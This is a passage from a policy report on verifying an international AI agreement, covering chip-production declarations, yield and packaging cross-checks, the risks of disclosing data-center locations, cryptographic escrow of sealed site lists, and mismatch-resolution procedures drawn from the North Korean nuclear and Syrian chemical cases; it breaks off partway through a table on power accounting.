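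Software could help track chips after delivery by estimating their location from how quickly they respond to trusted servers, but it provides little information during shipping and storage, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026). Trade reports cover that stage, so the two methods would work well together.

### Transfers that appear in neither report

Two governments can also agree to leave a transfer out, or make the same mistake. The delivery of at least four Russian tanks to Belarus was public knowledge in 2017, but neither country reported it to the UN register. When chips are smuggled, both governments may be unaware of the transfer. Reports that match are therefore weak evidence of complete reporting on a route where both governments want the trade to stay hidden.

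Comparing export and import reports also does not reveal computing power rented from abroad, because the host country may have correctly reported every chip as an import. According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

Trade reports also don't cover what a country makes for itself. States can voluntarily list weapons from their own factories in the UN register, but only four did so in 2022. Nearly all Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, so a chip in an American data center has usually crossed a border. Most of Huawei's AI chips, however, may never have left China. An agreement that relied on trade reports would therefore reveal much more about American computing power than about China's.

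## Declaring chip fabrication and packaging capacity

Trade reports miss chips that stay in the country that made them, as most of Huawei's do, so a verification body would need figures from the factories. Knowing the factories' capacity would also let it calculate how fast a hidden stock could grow. Lorvia, the invented country whose chip balance had a gap, declared making 50,000 AI chips that year. If inspectors had confirmed that its plants could make at most 60,000, its own production could have added no more than 10,000 undeclared chips. This limit would not cover chips hidden in earlier years or smuggled in.

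Chip factories are also few and large. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that plants for leading AI chips are too big and complex for anyone to build one in secret today. They expect this to change if weaker chips become enough to break an agreement, but argue that a secret factory would still be easier to find than the secret data centers it supplied.

### From wafer to server

A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that is later cut into rectangular pieces called dies. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor quickly. A third kind of plant does advanced packaging, setting the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains. Technicians then test the finished chip, and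 a server maker installs it.

| Step | Main firms in 2026 | China's own chain |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (processor) wafers | TSMC, about 90% of advanced capacity | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | CXMT, so far a maker of ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 70% | SJ Semiconductor and others |
| Test | Packaging firms and specialist test firms | Chinese packaging firms |
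| Server assembly | Many, including Dell and Supermicro | Many |

TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The 90 percent figure for TSMC is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of 85 to 95 percent. The memory shares are for the second quarter and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). They add up to 101 percent because of rounding. CXMT had 10 percent of the wider memory market but does not appear in the HBM ranking. Its HBM output may be too small to list or unknown to outsiders.

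The packaging share is calculated from investors' estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). CoWoS is TSMC's name for its packaging method. The investors put TSMC's capacity at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month and other firms' at 50,000 to 60,000. TSMC does not publish its capacity, and Epoch uses a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. A declaration would replace these estimates with a number that inspectors could check.

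### What a plant would declare

Each plant's entry would list its location, owner and process (the generation of manufacturing technology it uses). It would also list monthly capacity, actual output, yield (the share of dies that work), customers and key machines. Memory makers would report stacks instead of wafers, and server makers would report chips received and servers shipped.

Capacity and output both matter. If a plant could process 10,000 wafers a month but reports 6,000, either some of its machines are idle or its operator is underreporting. The plant's electricity use and purchases of blank wafers should help to show which.

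Inspectors can use the list of machines as a second check on capacity. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, so its delivery records should match the fabs' lists. This check works less well for China, which cannot buy EUV machines and uses older types that Japanese companies also make. The Additional Protocol's reports on makers of nuclear equipment are a precedent for asking ASML to report too.

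Packaging plants should report how many finished chips they can package in a month, as well as how many wafers they can process. TSMC plans to move some packaging from round wafers to rectangular panels, with pilot production in mid-2027, according to TrendForce. An agreement that counted only wafers would miss these lines.

### From wafers to chips

To turn wafers into chips, an inspector first needs the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer. A common approximation is

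$$\text{dies per wafer} \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $S$ is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. An H100 die measures about 814 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds $86.8 - 23.4$, or about 63 whole dies. If 80 percent of them work (an assumed yield), a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month gets

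$$10{,}000 \times 63 \times 0.80 = 504{,}000$$

working dies.

If the fab declares a yield of 79 percent instead, it can hide 6,300 dies a month, or about 75,600 a year. Once packaged, one month's hidden dies could complete a prohibited training run in under five days (at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, as before). Public data could not expose a lie that small. Epoch estimates TSMC's wafer output from its revenue, and its 2025 figures for one process were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of another research firm, SemiAnalysis.

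Yield also changes for legitimate reasons, as engineers keep fixing faults in a new process. A die with a few faults may still be usable, because designers include spare sections and switch off the bad ones. Two honest manufacturers could therefore count the same die differently.

Requiring fabs to account for every die, working or rejected, would be safer. Each month, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers at 80 percent yield produces 126,000 rejects. If the fab had to keep these until inspectors had counted them and tested a sample, it would need a broken die to replace every good one it falsely reported as a reject.

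Many newer chips contain two dies. With dies of the same size and yield, the same 10,000 wafers would make at most 252,000 two-die chips. An inspector who assumed one die per chip would think that half the output was missing. Understating yield by one percentage point would hide 3,150 chips. If each were as fast as a Blackwell, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that would be about 7,900 H100-equivalents. Plants should report dies and finished chips separately for each model.

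### Checking the fab against its suppliers and customers

A hidden die is useless for AI until it is packaged with memory. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so 504,000 chips need 2.52 million stacks, and another 6,300 chips need 31,500 more. If 30 H100s fit on a packaging wafer (a round figure for illustration), the extra chips also need 210 more packaging wafers. To hide them, the fab would need the memory maker and the packaging plant to falsify their records too, and the three are often in different countries.

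Packaging failures weaken this check, because a failed attempt can ruin both the die and the memory attached to it. At a hypothetical failure rate of 2 percent, a plant handling 504,000 dies a month would scrap about 10,000 dies and 50,000 memory stacks. The plant could report 6,300 good chips as part of that scrap, so inspectors would have to count rejects at packaging plants too.

Honest records from different plants can fail to match because of timing. Epoch AI estimates that a die spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting before packaging begins. At the output in the example, 116,000 to 465,000 dies would be at this stage at any moment, many times the number the fab was trying to hide. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes this effect with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of which had used logic wafers but no memory or packaging by the end of September 2025. All the plants should therefore declare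 their stocks of unpackaged dies and unused memory on the same date.

Finished chips can also sit in storage, where a list of data centers would not include them. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so this stock had about 19 times the computing speed of Marrow Creek.

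The cross-check is weakest where one government controls every step. If SMIC made a die, CXMT supplied the memory and SJ Semiconductor did the packaging, Chinese officials could coordinate all three sets of records. Inspectors would then have to rely on what they counted in the plants.

### Lines shared with phone chips

Most advanced fabs also make chips for phones and laptops. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. That left roughly 2.9 million advanced logic wafers for other chips. If fabs secretly switched 1 percent of those wafers to H100s, they would produce nearly 1.5 million dies a year at 80 percent yield.

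Scher and colleagues think that monitoring would barely affect other products, because today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The difference is obvious even on an uncut wafer, which holds about 640 phone processors of a typical size (100 square millimetres), ten times the number of H100s it can hold. A designer could evade this check by dividing an AI chip into many small dies, but a packaging plant would then have to join them.

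Packaging and memory plants deserve the closest attention, with a simpler check on total wafers at the fabs. The packaging shortage has probably made secret work harder, since a plant with a queue of customers has little capacity to spare. But secret packaging will become easier as spare capacity grows. TrendForce's report forecasts that the gap between supply and demand will shrink from about 20 percent in June to 10 percent by the end of 2026, and that conditions will ease further in 2027.

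### Tracking, halts and caps in the draft agreement

Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would coordinate the tracking of each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging, sale and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. The article also covers memory plants. A plant that cannot be tracked, or where tracking has not yet been set up, would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts its arrangements.

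The article does not explicitly require states to declare their plants' capacity, though inspectors would need that figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspecting fabs with cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, partly to confirm that they have the capacity they claim.

Chip-making machines would be harder to sell than chips, even between members, because each sale would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because a chip lasts only a few years, while a country could join the agreement, use the machines to build up its fabs, and then leave. The United States and China could each veto new equipment for the other's fabs. China in particular might see this as a way to make its current disadvantage permanent.

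The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include production tracking but only two include caps. A cap on output would leave production capacity in place, so a state that used a tenth of its capacity and then left the agreement could soon increase production tenfold. Inspectors should therefore know the capacity of idle lines, and a strict agreement might have to limit capacity as well as output.

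If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. A ban would be simpler to verify, but it would also rule out new chips for permitted uses, and inspectors would still need to visit fabs that made other products.

### Closed plants and watched gates

States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most have since been verifiably destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues. That is a good precedent for declaring factories as well as stocks, but those plants made something the treaty bans. When a plant is closed, inspectors mainly have to check that nobody restarts it. For a closed fab, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring. Most chip fabs would keep running, though, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted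 output from secret output.

The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of medium-range missiles, offers a method for monitoring plants that are in operation. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories around the clock. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the vehicles or the factories. This let inspectors be fairly sure that no banned missile had left while the host kept its manufacturing secrets.

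Chips are much easier to get past a gate. A standard wafer carrier holds 25 wafers, and one person can lift it. At 80 percent yield, 25 H100 wafers contain 1,260 working dies. Inspectors would have to scan every parcel leaving a fab, and the scan might still not show what kind of die was inside. Watching the gates makes more sense at server factories, where the chips leave in heavy racks, although there are many more server factories than fabs.

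### Trade secrets

A fab's yield largely determines its costs, and its customer list would show rivals who is preparing a new product. Chinese officials would also worry that the United States could use a list of SMIC's machines to see which foreign equipment the company depends on and tighten export controls.

An international body could keep these details confidential, as with chip counts. In a bilateral deal, the records could stay in the plant, and inspectors could read them there but not copy them. Inspectors could still remember a yield figure, but not thousands of pages of machine logs. The draft already bars inspectors from removing data from sites where they check training runs.

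### Taiwan

China's objection to treating Taiwan as a state matters most for chip production, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Packaging is becoming concentrated there too. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

Scher and colleagues propose modeling Taiwan's role in an AI agreement on its existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar commitment on AI and open its chip plants to routine inspections, challenge inspections or both.

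This would settle the legal form, but chips raise a harder political problem than Taiwan's reactors did. China would sit on the council that oversees the inspectors and would want assurance that TSMC was not secretly supplying the United States. Taiwan would probably not want Chinese inspectors in its most valuable factories. Inspectors from other countries could do the work, if China accepted their findings.

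The draft's trade rules would also put pressure on Taiwan. They presume refusal of any sale of chip-making machines outside the member states, so TSMC could lose access to new ASML equipment without a special exemption. If China and Taiwan could not agree on how to track TSMC's output, a strict reading of the rule on halts would stop most of the world's AI chip production. The Taiwanese arrangement would therefore have to be ready before the agreement took effect.

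### What Europe asks chip makers

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law, the *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), that would let it demand some of the same data. Companies would normally answer the Commission's survey of the chip industry voluntarily. If there were a risk of serious shortages, the Commission could require answers from individual companies, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. If the member states' governments declared a full crisis, it could ask every company in the supply chain about its production capacity.

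Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains that the new act's crisis powers largely repeat those already in law under the 2023 Chips Act, but extend them from production plants to the whole supply chain. The new act was still a proposal that legislators could change when the law firm published its briefing in August.

The proposal shows that a government can define chip capacity as something companies must report, but it would be a poor basis for a declaration. The Commission could ask only for what it needed to deal with a shortage, and in a crisis it could not request information whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security. Companies that joined a new data-sharing platform would be exempt from individual requests before a crisis. The maximum fine for a false answer would be €300,000, roughly the price of ten H100s. Europe also makes almost none of the most advanced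 chips.

During a crisis, a European company that answered a foreign government's questions about its chip business would have to give the Commission the same information. The most useful data would concern ASML. If ASML told the US government where its machines had gone, it would have to tell the Commission too, and the Commission could compare the answer with what the fabs reported.

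## Sharing data-center locations when the list could guide an attack

A register of every AI data center in a country, with coordinates, chip counts and power supplies, would help both inspectors and anyone who wanted to bomb the sites. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) says the same problem has held up nuclear talks with North Korea. Under American plans, North Korea would have started by declaring perhaps 100 to 200 sites in detail, and the United States would have kept a list of targets if the talks then collapsed.

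### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that firefighting added water damage. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

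Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power and networks, so that the region can survive losing one. The March strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones, though most customers had already moved elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

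Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an American air force contractor, said that classified work stays in US-only facilities but that some contractors' data might have been affected.

In April the Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site that the Emirati firm G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the threat was conditional on the United States attacking Iranian power plants. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct.

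The United Arab Emirates now seems likely to spread the rest of a planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, and officials are considering putting parts of it underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says the work is going as planned. In October, Iran again warned that American data centers in the region would be at risk if the United States attacked, according to *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

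### What an attacker would learn

Iran found the Amazon data centers it wanted without a declaration, even though Amazon does not usually reveal how many it has. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A capable state would therefore learn almost nothing new from the coordinates of a site the size of Marrow Creek, though they might help a militia that has no satellites.

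A list would reveal more about smaller military sites and backup sites. A company can keep operating after losing one building if others take over its work, but an attacker who knew which buildings were the backups could hit them all at the same time.

Internal details are more sensitive than locations. An AI version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol might require a map of each site's substations and cooling plants. An attacker could use the map to shut down all 60 megawatts of Marrow Creek by destroying a few transformers, which can take years to replace. The chip counts would show which sites were worth attacking. Unfortunately, inspectors also need declarations most for small, obscure sites, which they are least likely to find any other way.

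### Deterrent or temptation

Some researchers see a data center's vulnerability to attack as an advantage. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips into fewer places, partly because the chips would then be easier to disable. A government considering breaking the agreement would know that others could stop it before it finished, so it would have less reason to try.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centers if not. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues leave this recommendation out of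 their draft because they think a data center could probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings, and many are already near cities.

But exposed sites could also tempt two rival governments to strike first in a crisis, if each believes the other could destroy its computing power within hours. Each would also have a reason to bury or scatter its chips beforehand, as the Emirates may do. The draft limits how far states can scatter chips, so a state that feared attack would have to choose between protecting its chips this way and complying.

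The temptation to strike first is weaker with data centers than it was with nuclear missiles. Destroying an enemy's missiles might prevent retaliation, but a country that loses its data centers still has its missiles and can bomb the attacker's data centers in return. The temptation would grow if armed forces came to depend on a few large sites, or if one side thought the other was weeks away from a decisive lead in AI.

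Deterrence works best when both sides have about as much to lose, when inspectors can tell a violation from a false alarm, and when a site can be shut down without bombing it, for example by cutting its power. None of these conditions held in the Gulf. Iran had little comparable computing power to lose, and it was retaliating for air strikes, not for a violation of any AI rule. The case for deterrence is stronger between the United States and China, whose largest sites are already exposed to each other, but deterrence would do little to protect a small country with a hostile neighbour.

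### Rivals that exchange locations

Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams through a separate, classified agreement. This kept the details from everyone else, but each side still gave them to the country most likely to attack it. Both could accept this risk because satellites had already found the missile silos and neither side had to reveal where its submarines were at sea. Even if a strike had destroyed every declared site, the country attacked could have retaliated with its submarines. An agreement that required states to declare every AI cluster would leave them without a similar hidden reserve of chips.

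India and Pakistan exchange the locations of their nuclear installations for a different purpose, to tell each other what not to attack. They agreed in 1988 not to attack these sites, and they have exchanged the coordinates every 1 January since 1992. They did so in 2002, when their armies were massed along the border, and in 2026, less than eight months after they fired missiles and drones at each other.

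The arrangement has gaps. Neither country publishes its list, each decides for itself what to include, and there are no inspections. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. The pledge's effect is also hard to know, because both countries have another reason to spare reactors: the fallout could reach their own people. Bombing a data center spreads no radiation, so countries would have less reason to keep a similar pledge for AI.

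Even so, a pledge that protected only declared sites would give states something in return for declaring them. It would be more credible for sites that did no military work, since an attacker could not use the excuse Iran gave in Bahrain. But it would not bind countries outside the agreement, and it would remove the threat that Scher and colleagues rely on to deter cheating. Negotiators could make an exception for states that break the rules, but under the draft, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

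### Who needs to see what

If a worldwide AI agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on sharing factory addresses, Iran could request the addresses of data centers in the Emirates. Addresses would therefore need stricter handling than they get for chemicals, perhaps along these lines:

| Information | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| National total of chips, number of sites in each region | All parties |
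| Exact location and chip count of ordinary sites | A few officials at the verification body |
| Exact location of military and backup sites | Inspectors about to visit |
| Floor plans, power feeds, cooling plants | Inspectors, on site only |

In a bilateral deal, only the last two rows would keep much from the rival.

A state could also give a rough location first and the exact one when inspectors arrive. Existing nuclear agreements give coordinates to the nearest minute, which in North Korea marks out a rectangle of about 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres, according to Philippe and colleagues. Anyone could spot a 60-megawatt data center in an area that small, while a server room in a city would be hidden among hundreds of buildings. To hide large sites, the state would have to name only the province, and the verification body could then no longer check an address against power-company records before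 a visit. The state would also get some warning. If it named the site when the inspectors landed and they took 12 hours to get there, it could remove a few racks from Marrow Creek, though it could not empty the site.

Military sites need separate rules. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might think this unfair. These rules also give governments a reason to call ordinary data centers military. A cap on the share of chips at such sites would help, but a country with 10 million H100-equivalents could still keep 100,000 of them there under a 1 percent cap, enough to complete a prohibited training run in about seven hours (at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, as before).

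### A sealed list

Philippe and colleagues propose a way for a state to commit itself to a complete list without showing it to anyone. Two of them, Glaser and Philippe, had already explored the idea for nuclear warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), where they noted that most states were reluctant to declare their warheads at all.

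The method, called a cryptographic escrow, uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text, or find a second text with the same code. For a country with four sites, of which Marrow Creek is the fourth, it would work like this:

1. The state writes an entry for each site and adds a long random number. Without that number, a rival could try out likely entries until one produced the right code.
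2. The state hashes each entry, which gives four codes, $h_1$ to $h_4$.
3. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes them again, until a single code is left:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\ H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

4. It gives the inspectors only this root, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.
5. When the inspectors are due to visit Marrow Creek, the state shows them that entry with its random number, together with $h_3$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. The inspectors repeat the calculation. If they get the same root, the entry was on the original list and nobody has changed it since.

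If the state had sealed a count of 24,000 H100s and tried to change it to 27,600 before the visit, the root would not match. The inspectors would learn nothing about the other three sites. The state can also seal an entry in two layers, so that it can reveal the location first and wait until just before an inspection to reveal the chip count.

Philippe and colleagues also link the list to a map by dividing North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, one arcminute apart, and giving every point an entry, even if nothing is there. If inspectors suspect a particular spot, the state has to open that entry and show whether it had listed a site. The inspectors can visit a listed site later, but they carry out a special inspection if no site was listed. The same grid over the mainland United States would have about 5 million points, which an ordinary computer could hash in under a minute.

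### What can go wrong with a sealed list

A state could still leave a site out of the sealed list. To catch the omission, inspectors would need some reason to ask about that location, and they would rarely have one for a cluster of 16 chips in an office. A state could also seal a false chip count, which inspectors would discover only when they visited.

The agreement would need to limit inspectors' questions about the map. An inspector who could ask about every point could learn the whole list, and one who asked only about the land around large substations could get most of it fairly quickly. The state would also learn from each question where its rival has been looking.

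Philippe and colleagues say that confidence would grow faster if inspectors could pick sites at random, though North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with sites that others already know about. If inspectors picked random points on the map, only about one in a thousand would contain a site, because there would be 150 sites on 151,200 points. So the state would also have to seal a numbered list of its sites, and inspectors could pick a number from it.

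Sealed entries are also of little use for a chip balance. The state could announce a national total, but inspectors could not check it by adding up the sealed figures, or notice if the same serial numbers appeared at two sealed sites. Other cryptographic methods can prove that hidden numbers add up to a stated total, but they cannot show that the numbers are accurate.

The North Korean plan assumes a freeze, in which the state stops moving weapons between sites. But new chips arrive at data centers every week, so a state would have to keep updating its list and seal each new version. Philippe and colleagues would have the state sign each list and include the code of the previous one, which would stop it from changing earlier lists. If a state added a secret site just before it expected to be caught, inspectors could ask it to open the same point in the earlier lists to see whether it had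 declared the site then.

The hash functions that seal the list could fail. Researchers have broken older ones, usually after years of warning. Each side could choose a function it trusts and combine the two, so that the list would stay sealed as long as either function was sound.

UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests a related method for missile silos that needs no treaty partner. A state seals its declaration, public random numbers determine which silo to check, and satellite images are used to confirm that it is empty. This would not work for chips, because satellite images cannot show whether the racks in a data center are empty.

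The escrow also protects fewer sites over time, because a state cannot reseal an entry once it has opened it. After a few years of inspections, a rival would know where most of the data centers are, and they are hard to move. Gradual disclosure suits the North Korean case, where the escrow is meant to reveal everything by the end of the talks, but an AI agreement might have to last for decades. It would make more sense to declare the large commercial sites openly, since rivals can find them anyway, and to seal only the military and backup sites. Inspectors would then have to visit the sealed sites rarely, because frequent visits would soon reveal them all.

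## Resolving a mismatch between what is declared and what is observed

Inspectors who compare a declaration with deliveries, power bills and racks will regularly find mismatches, most of which will be honest mistakes. The procedure for resolving mismatches must clear these up quickly without giving a cheating state time to remove evidence.

### From a question to a referral

Nuclear and chemical inspectors follow roughly the same steps. The deadlines below come from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

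1. The inspectors record the declared figure, the figure they observed, and how and when they measured it.
2. They check their own work, for example by repeating the measurement with another instrument or sending a second sample to another laboratory.
3. They ask the state to explain. Under the chemical convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly and should get an answer within ten days. It can also ask through the Executive Council, the convention's governing committee, which has 24 hours to pass the question on. The other state again has ten days.
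4. The state may correct its declaration, and the inspectors check the correction.
5. If doubts remain, the inspectors ask for more access. The IAEA must normally let a state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. It then gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting.
6. The dispute goes to a political body. A member of the chemical convention whose doubts remain after 60 days can request a special session of all the members. At the IAEA, the director general reports non-compliance to the board, which calls on the state to put things right and informs the UN Security Council, as Carlson and colleagues explain.

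These deadlines are too long for an AI agreement. Under the same assumptions as before, 3,000 hidden H100s could complete a prohibited training run in the ten days allowed for an answer. As soon as inspectors ask about a mismatch, the agreement should let them require the operator to preserve its logs and leave its racks in place.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first report, on 4 May, it said it had separated plutonium from used fuel once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams, far less than a bomb needs.

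Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped equipment in the reprocessing plant to collect traces. The samples could be dated because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After $t$ years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

$$R = 2^{t/14.3} - 1$$

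where 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241. A ratio of 0.10 means that someone separated the plutonium about two years earlier, and 0.16 means about three. The North Korean samples had several different ages, which pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there was probably more plutonium somewhere.

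The IAEA asked North Korea for explanations and found them inadequate. American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea seemed to have disguised. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection. A safeguards agreement allows this when a state's information is not enough for the agency to do its job. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

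On 25 February the IAEA's board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, and it reported the country's non-compliance to the Security Council. The procedure took eleven months.

The Security Council only urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, which it suspended in June. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors record where each rod had been, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. A deal with the United States that year postponed the disputed inspections, and they never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

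### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also declared 26 sites.

Bashar al-Assad's government then amended this declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW's inspectors, according to UN News (2025). The inspectors raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open in June 2025, as a United Nations record from that month shows. One issue concerned a factory that Syria said had never made chemical weapons. By late 2020 the inspectors had concluded that the factory had been used to produce nerve agent or load it into weapons.

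The OPCW's members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. They had not done so during seven years of questions about Syria's chemical weapons declaration.

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites. In March 2026, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, said that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that May. According to Arab 48 (2026), Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 rockets like those used in Eastern Ghouta.

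In June Syria declared the munitions, another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to a UN transcript (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The munitions were empty, so they do not show how much nerve agent Assad's government had hidden. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. In early November its inspectors identified more suspected equipment, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

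Russia, which had backed Assad, accuses the OPCW's staff of dragging out the case for more than a decade in search of "so-called concealed elements", according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). The discoveries in May badly weaken that complaint because they showed that concealed weapons existed. A more reasonable worry is that the procedure has no natural end, since inspectors can always think of another site to visit.

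### Telling error from deceit

The error in North Korea's declaration suggested deceit because it was too big to be a slip. An official can miscopy a weight, but the staff of a reprocessing plant were unlikely to forget two extra rounds of reprocessing. North Korea then refused the inspections that might have cleared it.

Syria was harder to judge because a country at war could plausibly lose track of some munitions and records. But the government kept changing its account, often after inspectors had found something, and questions remained after 20 amendments to its declaration. This pattern counted against it more than any single gap did. Inspectors got much stronger evidence only after the government fell, when they gained access to documents, witnesses and sites.

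Obstruction is a useful sign of deceit, but it can mislead. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed most of its banned weapons. In North Korea's case, the IAEA's board did not have to prove intent, because the agency's rules let the board act when the agency cannot verify a declaration. An AI agreement should copy this rule, although it would sometimes penalise an honest state with bad records.

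### Eight thousand chips and 12 megawatts

Suppose Orrin Cloud, Marrow Creek's operator, declares 8,000 H100s at another site. The utility's meter shows an average draw of 12 megawatts over a month, but inspectors expected 8 to 11.

Comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need is called power accounting. The expected draw is

$$P = N \times s \times f \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the maximum power of a server divided by its number of chips, $f$ is the average fraction of that maximum in use, and $c$ adds cooling, networking and electrical losses. NVIDIA rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so $s$ is 1.275. If $f$ is between 0.7 and 0.9 and $c$ between 1.12 and 1.2 (assumed ranges), 8,000 chips draw 8 to 11 megawatts. The 1.5 kilowatts per chip used earlier is higher because a site's power supply has to cover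 its peaks.

On these assumptions, 12 megawatts would supply about 8,700 to 12,000 chips, so Orrin could be hiding anywhere from 700 to 4,000. It could also be hiding none, for several reasons:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
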